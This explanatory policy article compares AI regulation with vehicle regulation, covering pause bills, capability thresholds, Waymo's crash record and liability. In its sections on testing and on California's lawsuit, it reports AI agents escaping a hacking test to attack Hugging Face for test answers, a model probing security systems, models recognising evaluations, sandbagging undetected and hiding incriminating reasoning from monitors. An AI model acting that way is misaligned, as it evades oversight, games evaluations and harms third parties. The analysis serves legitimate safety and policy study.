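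The argument also assumes that small failures teach too little about large ones. Sanders and Casar themselves cite incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, causing limited damage that investigators could measure. If more capable systems would fail in similar ways, regulators can learn from such incidents and tighten the rules step by step. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. This disagreement matters more than the exact probability, and current evidence cannot settle it because the systems in question do not exist yet.

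### Lost benefits and rivals abroad

A ban would also lead to deaths if superintelligence would have cured diseases. About 60 million people die each year. On the generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a ban that delays it by 20 years would lead to 600 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the ban saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. If it removes only half of the risk, the original risk has to be above 15 per cent.

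This calculation omits future generations, and counting them makes extinction much worse. It also omits what existing and specialised AI could achieve during a ban, which means that delay would sacrifice less. Casar is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs from AI. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up some benefits. They would lift the ban once researchers had a years-long record of solving control problems and other safeguards were in place, but say that this could take decades. A shorter ban would give up fewer benefits, and they accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

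President Trump objects that the country that builds superintelligence first will win. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, according to Roll Call. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would order the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would start whether or not one had been reached.

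Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, a developer elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years. Their proposed agreement therefore needs global enforcement. They acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept it, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

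SB 27 has the same problem. If it slowed American developers by a year while Chinese developers kept their present pace, the three-month lead that Raschka measured would disappear. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, because the slowdown would then affect them too. Supporters would use the extra year to seek federal and international rules, so much of the bill's value depends on whether they succeed.

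## Rules triggered by tests of what a model can do

The Sanders-Casar bill would ban systems that can hack computers or automate AI research, but it sets no level for either ability. AI companies already set such levels, called capability thresholds, for their own models. Duties or restrictions apply when a model's tested or expected ability exceeds the threshold. Like an outcome-based rule, a capability threshold leaves open how the developer built the model, but it can take effect before anyone suffers harm. A small model distilled from a larger one can hack well and still stay below a compute threshold, but a hacking test would catch it.

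In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had crossed one of their own thresholds. OpenAI relied mainly on test results and Anthropic on a forecast.

### Astra and OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" level and a stricter "Critical" one. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

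OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100 per cent, but a perfect score does not show how much further the ability goes, and Astra might have seen solutions during training. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

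Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. In the browser, it combined previously unknown flaws so that merely opening a file let Astra run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it gave an ordinary user's account full control.

The rating still took judgement. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, but the expert tests that OpenAI described cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI inferred that Astra could break into many others. That is reasonable for a safety rule, because waiting until Astra had done so would defeat the rule's purpose. But two companies with the same results could disagree about the rating, whereas officials who check a carmaker's average against 49.5 grams don't have to make such a judgement.

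OpenAI also acted before it was sure, announcing on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

### What the rating changed

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even inside the company. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra and limited who could open them. It monitored all work in which Astra used tools and alerted staff who could stop the work. New versions had to pass tests of whether they respect limits before employees could use them widely as coding agents. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet these rules.

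Customers got a restricted model, and only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the rest, about one attempt in twelve.

The Critical level therefore triggers a requirement for safeguards rather than a ban. The April 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI decides what is adequate. The rating delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks.

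In a separate case, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after other OpenAI models did actual harm, breaking into Hugging Face in July while taking a hacking test. Testing a dangerous ability can therefore cause the damage the test is meant to prevent, a problem that does not arise when a car is tested on laboratory rollers.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that other dangerous abilities arrive before anyone is ready. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for this that can be reached in two ways. Models could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or Anthropic could "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. In the second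 case, the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If, in a normal year, the computing used for training grows threefold and better methods make each operation three times as useful, the combined effect is that of a ninefold increase in computing. Two such years in one would have the effect of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive might not double the rate, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

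METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before therefore falls almost exactly at the threshold. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment at Anthropic's invitation. They take no payment for such work, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). They studied internal data, interviewed about 15 employees and measured progress with an index that combines many test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main result of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

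The result depends on how the researchers analyse the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and only 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The last column of the table converts each pace into a year's growth in effective computing, using the ninefold example.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Growth in a year |
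|---|---|---|
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| Highest estimate for Anthropic | 2.9 | 585-fold |

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the speed-up and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. The size and cause of the speed-up both matter for the threshold, and both are uncertain.

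### Crossing a threshold by forecast

Anthropic's own view changed within three months. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the unredacted version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers closest to the question, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

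On 9 November Anthropic published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day it filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for selling shares to the public. Zinner found that Anthropic said in this filing that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

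There is good reason to allow forecasts, because test scores reflect research that has already happened. If a speed-up begins in January and the first models to benefit are ready in July, the scores will not show it for six months, and one good model does not establish a trend. In the 2 November version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. A company that waits for proof may therefore adopt its safeguards too late.

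However, outsiders cannot check the decision. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers go faster, which may well be true.

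A carmaker usually wants a low emissions rating, but it is less clear whether an AI company wants to cross this threshold. Crossing it brings extra safety work and bad publicity, yet investors might welcome news that research is speeding up. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, which gives some protection against invented claims. A better safeguard would be a forecast with a number and a date, such as research at 2.5 times the old pace by July 2027, which METR could later compare with the results.

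### A threshold that the company can rewrite

Once Anthropic has crossed the threshold, it plans to log all critical steps in developing its models and use AI to search the logs for threats, including misbehaviour by AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour more thoroughly and publish reports that outsiders review, but it does not plan to stop training.

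In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic promised to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be certain the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful set the pace. It therefore recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone.

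This is another case of substitution, because customers and researchers could move to a rival with weaker safeguards. That risk is at least as good a reason for rules that bind every developer as it is for one developer to make a weaker promise. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

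Between February and July 2026 Anthropic issued five versions of its policy. Some revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but if the company can change at any time what happens when a model crosses a threshold, the threshold is more useful as a public warning than as a limit.

### Why a test can give the wrong answer

A test reveals only the abilities that the testers draw out. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, or because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. OpenAI tested Astra's hacking with the access it gives trusted security experts. That is the right choice for a safety rating, since ordinary customers' settings would have hidden some of the ability. The opposite error is also possible, because a model that has already seen the answers, a problem known as contamination, looks more capable than it is.

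Tests also become less informative as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Once the best models solve nearly every task, a regulator can no longer tell a model just above the threshold from one far beyond it. Harder tasks take experts longer to write and mark.

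Abilities can also grow after the test, as developers add tools, further training or more computing for each answer. A rating given at release is therefore out of date as soon as somebody builds better software around the model. Developers can allow for this by setting the threshold below the dangerous level and retesting regularly. Retesting does little good once anyone can download the model, because the developer can't take it back.

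### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but an AI model can learn to recognise that it is being tested without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

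Recognising a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way afterwards, but it makes good behaviour in the test harder to interpret. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them a way to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra may respect limits better, or it may have judged that the opportunity was a trap. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI expanded its account of the tests' limitations to say that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

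Checking models on ordinary work is the nearest equivalent to testing a car on real roads. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but some of the fall could come from misbehaviour that is harder to see. Some of OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there.

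A model can also do worse on a test than it is able to. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests, Astra could do so without the monitors noticing. This doesn't show how Astra behaves without such instructions.

If a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous skills, its developer could underestimate what it can do. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 50 hacking tasks out of 100, and a model that could solve 60 solves only 40. The company would wrongly place the model below the threshold.

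This kind of error makes a capability threshold least reliable for the most capable models. A high score is strong evidence that a model has an ability, provided the model had not seen the answers, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Rules should therefore require more proof from a developer who wants to avoid a restriction than from a regulator who wants to impose one.

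### Who must test, and who may check

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test models with systemic risk, including by trying to make them misbehave. When the Commission evaluates a model itself, it can appoint independent experts and demand access. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to define unacceptable levels of risk in advance and, with some exceptions, to let qualified outsiders test their models.

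California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The largest of these developers must publish how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. They must follow what they publish and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They must also disclose how much outsiders took part in the assessments, though the law does not require them to involve outsiders. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

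SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company choose the thresholds. Anthropic covers the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so a model that crosses the threshold in its voluntary policy does not necessarily create any duty under California law.

In both places, compute largely decides who has to test. This loses much of the advantage of testing abilities, because a strong distilled model can still go untested if it was trained with too little compute. Requiring every developer to test would burden thousands of harmless projects, but a short, cheap screening test for hacking or biological skills could cover far more models than a full evaluation.

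American federal officials have had an informal role. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to new models after cybersecurity reviews by the Trump administration, according to Iran Herald's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review*. Chan and Huamani write that the administration has otherwise encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

Outside evaluators can still make a difference without legal powers. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey. But Anthropic chose to give METR access, and the company could redact any non-public information in METR's November reports. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only with the company's permission or a legal power to demand access, whereas anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust on the road.

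## Self-driving cars regulated by their crash record

Tests of AI models are used to predict harm, but regulators can count the harm from driverless taxis, because crashes on public roads are hard to hide and companies have to report them. The largest operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo says its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

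### The duty to report crashes

Since 2021 the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The rule applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot avoid reporting by having the software hand over to a human just before impact. Triggers include a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag going off, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. At first companies also had to report any physical contact, and one reported that a car had scraped its underside entering a car park. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for minor damage to roughly the level at which human drivers must report a crash to the police.

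This duty to report crashes applies only to vehicles with automation, but the data it produces measure an outcome. Human drivers report a much smaller share of their crashes. NHTSA estimates that they leave 60 per cent of damage-only crashes and 32 per cent of injury crashes unreported.

Calculating a crash rate also depends on mileage, which the American rule does not require companies to report. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counts driverless crashes serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police. Between July 2021 and the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 and Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 41. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which gives a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. Cruise did not publish comparable figures, so its cars could have been more or less dangerous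 than Waymo's.

Because mileage data are missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all reporting companies ("ADS" stands for automated driving system). This can show that a company's cars have an unusually large share of rear-end crashes, for example, but it can't show whether they crash less often overall, because halving every type of crash would leave the mix unchanged.

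### Waymo against human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the main peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million miles and comes from Waymo's own researchers. They calculated the human crash rate by dividing the crashes in police records by the miles people drove in the same areas, excluding freeways. The largest reduction they found, compared with human drivers, was in crashes between vehicles at junctions.

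Waymo now repeats the calculation on its website as the mileage grows. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. This gives a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes and Waymo had about 180, or 82 per cent fewer. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the numbers are about 58 and 3.

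| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The ranges in the last column account only for random variation in Waymo's own counts. An error in the human baseline would shift the whole table.

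Rear-end crashes have fallen least, probably because the driver behind is usually the one who could have prevented them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were also hit from behind 40 per cent less often, but there were only 13 such crashes, so the true difference could be zero.

The institute's study is a useful check because it corrects for unreported crashes in a different way. Waymo adds an estimate of the crashes that people fail to report, whereas Teoh and colleagues read the accounts of 736 automated-vehicle crashes and kept only the 22 per cent that they judged a reasonable person would have reported. They found a crash rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, with a 95 per cent range of 60 to 75 per cent. The range does not account for possible errors in judging the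 accounts, many of which the companies had partly blacked out.

### Which human drivers?

The two studies differ most on San Francisco. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues found 35 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds. In Austin they found a crash rate 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but this figure is based on two Waymo crashes.

Much of the disagreement comes from the human baseline, which the table gives in injury crashes per million miles.

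| City | Teoh and colleagues | The same, adjusted for unreported crashes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The adjustment divides the institute's figure by 0.68, the share of injury crashes that people report. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, this explains almost all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is still more than three times the adjusted figure. Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap, because Waymo gives extra weight to the dense districts where its taxis work, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland.

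Waymo's baseline is better for judging whether its taxis make the streets they use safer, but the result then depends on how Waymo, the company being assessed, models those streets. Waymo publishes its miles and the human crash counts for small areas of each city, so an independent group could redo the San Francisco calculation.

Another criticism, which is correct, is that Waymo's injury figures are lower partly because some of its taxis have nobody inside to be hurt. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag went off are also down by 82 per cent.

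The results apply only to the places and conditions that Waymo has driven in. Its cars have driven in little or no snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance.

The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If such drivers cover 5 per cent of the miles and have 30 per cent of the injury crashes, excluding them would lower the baseline from 3.77 to about 2.8 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction from 82 to 76 per cent. Waymo would still be much safer than the remaining drivers, but cars that were 20 per cent safer than the average driver would be slightly more dangerous than a sober, attentive one.

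Britain chose the stricter comparison in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for road safety in Great Britain to improve. A vehicle must get technical approval and then authorisation to drive itself, and regulators keep checking it in use, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government consulted on ten draft principles until 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

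The British standard is closer to what passengers would want, but harder to check against data. Police record crashes, but nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover, so British officials will have to estimate a careful driver's crash rate or rely on simulations. Waymo, for example, simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and found that its software would have avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

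### Suspending a permit

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test automated cars, and further permits to test them without a driver and to offer them to the public. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety. A suspension has no set length, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

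In October 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and dragged her along the road. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, but let it continue testing with a safety driver. According to CBS News, the legal grounds included that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise also accepted a federal order for failing to report the crash fully. Cruise never resumed its driverless service, and its programme shut down.

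The DMV did not need to show that Cruise's crash rate was worse than human drivers', and without published mileage outsiders could not have checked. The misrepresentation ground may matter more for regulation by crash record, because a regulator that relies on companies' reports has to punish false ones severely, or companies will gain by hiding their worst crashes.

Waymo's case in November 2026 was different because nobody was hurt. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway service in other states too. To return, it must prove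 that its cars can handle roadworks and emergency vehicles.

The company pointed to its 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes, but that figure excludes freeways. The DMV let the taxis keep operating on ordinary streets, where their record is strong. The agency was right not to wait for a freeway crash rate, because a car that drives into closed lanes endangers road workers even if it hasn't hit anyone.

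NHTSA can also press for a recall, which for a driverless car usually means a software update. Waymo's June 2026 recall over closed freeway lanes was its sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* The company had already recalled its cars for driving into flooded roads and passing stopped school buses. Two more recalls in November, over closed lanes and police hand signals, covered its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

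A software update can reach every car within days, but it does not always work. On 6 November NHTSA began to examine whether the school-bus recall had solved the problem. Waymo had said the new software was on all its cars by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Federal investigators are also looking into a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries.

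### How many miles without a death

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference.

Suppose cars cause p deaths per mile on average. The chance that they drive N miles without a death is about e^(−pN). If that chance is below 5 per cent, a record with no deaths is good evidence that the true rate is lower than p. The chance reaches 5 per cent when pN = ln 20, which is about 3. So after N miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is

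p ≈ 3 / N

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than about 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. American roads see about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company has to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show that driverless cars are no worse. To show that they are twice as safe, it needs 550 million.

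Waymo's mileage in June 2026 was just short of the first figure. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the bound becomes 4.74 / N. The requirement also depends on the baseline. In Teoh and colleagues' data, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles per 100 million miles were in a fatal crash off the freeways in Waymo's cities. Against that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

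A short crash record is weak evidence of how safe a fleet is. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that the institute studied. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as they are would still have a one-in-three chance of none.

Serious injuries provide evidence much sooner than deaths because they are more common. With 58 expected and 3 observed, chance cannot explain the difference. Serious injuries are also a reasonable guide to deaths, since mostly the same kinds of crash cause both.

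The miles also have to come from cars that drive similarly. Waymo adds together the miles from every version of its software, as researchers usually do with older safety features such as automatic braking. If a new version behaved very differently, the old miles would be weak evidence of its safety.

### A disaster once in a thousand model-years

The same rule applies to any rare event. To show that an AI model causes a disaster no more than once in 1,000 model-years, where a model-year is one model in use for one year, a regulator would need about 3,000 model-years without a disaster. That would take 100 years with 30 advanced models in use, or about 13 years with the 235 that Epoch AI projects for 2030.

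Even that calculation is optimistic. Developers replace their models about every year, so most of the 3,000 model-years would come from systems unlike the newest ones. The models are also not independent, because a developer may train several on the same data or distil one from another, and they could therefore share a flaw.

The regulator also finds out that the rate is high only after a disaster happens. If the true rate were once in 100 model-years, 30 models would have a 26 per cent chance of causing one within a year. Learning this way would do great harm, and it would be impossible if the harm were irreversible, as people who want to ban superintelligence fear.

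Regulators would have to rely on smaller incidents, as they rely on serious injuries in road safety. For AI models, they could count attempts to get past security controls per hour of use, for example. But they don't know whether models that cause few small incidents also cause few disasters, a link that decades of crash data support for cars.

### Conditions that suit driverless taxis

Waymo's cars have had about 180 injury crashes, which is enough to measure a rate, and none was a catastrophe. Police and highway agencies had already measured how often human drivers crash. Each taxi has a known owner, who must report crashes and can be made to pay for damage, and the state can take the whole fleet off the road. Few other AI systems meet all of these conditions. If someone downloads an open model and uses it to write malicious software, there may be no report of the harm, no human rate to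 compare it with and no way to withdraw the model.

Under these conditions regulators rarely need to ban or require a particular sensor or software design. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, while Tesla relies on cameras. Engineers have argued for years about whether cameras alone are safe enough. Crash records could help answer that question if every company had to publish its mileage. Teoh and colleagues recommend a federal rule requiring companies to report mileage by month and location, with driverless miles separate from supervised ones. The rule would cost little because operators already know how far their cars go.

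## Liability, taxes and permits for AI

Regulators can judge Waymo by its crash rate because its cars have had enough crashes to calculate one. When an AI system does a kind of harm for the first time, there is no rate to measure, but a government or a victim can still sue the company. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July.

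### California's case against OpenAI

About 700 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI hacking test and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unreported flaw, and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face believes they were trying to get the answers to the test, while METR, which investigated in August, thought they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring it.

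Bonta makes two claims against OpenAI in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The first is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI removes some protections from its models while testing them, and Bonta alleges that it missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

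Bonta also writes that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had made only 27 of these incidents public. The complaint also describes an externality, in which everyone with a computer on the internet has to pay for protection against AI companies' experiments.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, remove the danger, pay restitution and surrender any profits from the practices. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count violations differently. In a case about pelvic implants, California judges counted each misleading communication, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay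 $302 million.

The court order could matter more than the money. A judge might tell OpenAI how to isolate its tests and who must watch them, as a safety regulator would. A suit over an effect could then lead to a detailed rule about one company's methods.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He also said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

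That is a weak legal defence. In a 1932 negligence case, an American appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for lost barges because the tugs had no working radios, although most owners did not supply them. It is a stronger complaint about policy, because OpenAI published reports on its incidents, and if states sue the companies that publish, other companies have a reason not to. But the gap between 27 and 80 suggests that OpenAI was already publishing selectively.

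Other states are pursuing the company too. Alabama issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

### Liability as an incentive

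A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose monitoring software costs $2 million a year and would prevent break-ins that do $5 million of damage. If the company has to pay for the damage, it buys the software even if no regulator requires it, and switches if it finds a way to do the same job for $1 million.

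Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Negligence is harder to apply to AI because a judge has to decide what counts as reasonable care in training or testing a model, and the industry has little settled practice to compare with.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argues that four factors determine whether liability works better than safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

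Two of the four factors favour liability for AI. Developers know far more about their models than officials do. Courts also cost money only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to inspect thousands of models that never hurt anyone.

The chance of a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. Hugging Face knew who had attacked it because OpenAI's agents left a trail and OpenAI admitted the attack. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to write malicious software, the victim may never learn which model was used. When a person does the harm, the developer can also argue that the person is to blame. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that British Columbia is testing that argument in its suit over a school shooting. The province alleges that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT.

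### Damage larger than the company

The biggest problem with liability is that a company may be unable to pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected cost to society is $100 million a year. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is a thousandth of $10 billion, or $10 million a year.

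| Damage | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the company | Share the company faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million | 100% |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $10 million | 10% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |

Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year and halves the chance of the $100 billion disaster. It cuts expected losses by $50 million a year for society but by only $5 million for the company, so a company that looks only at its own losses does not buy it. Its managers might buy it anyway, out of conscience or concern for reputation, but liability gives them too little reason to.

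The largest AI developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so it would take greater damage to exceed what they could pay. However, most of that value reflects investors' hopes of future profits, which would shrink quickly after a disaster. A court could then collect much less than the developer had been worth. Liability would also fail if the disaster killed most people, because no courts would remain to enforce it.

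The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes a small harm that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to account for the catastrophic damages that nobody could have collected. In the example above, $90 million a year of expected cost goes unpaid. If the same carelessness also has a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing a $1 million break-in, the court would have to add $900 million to each break-in award to cover this.

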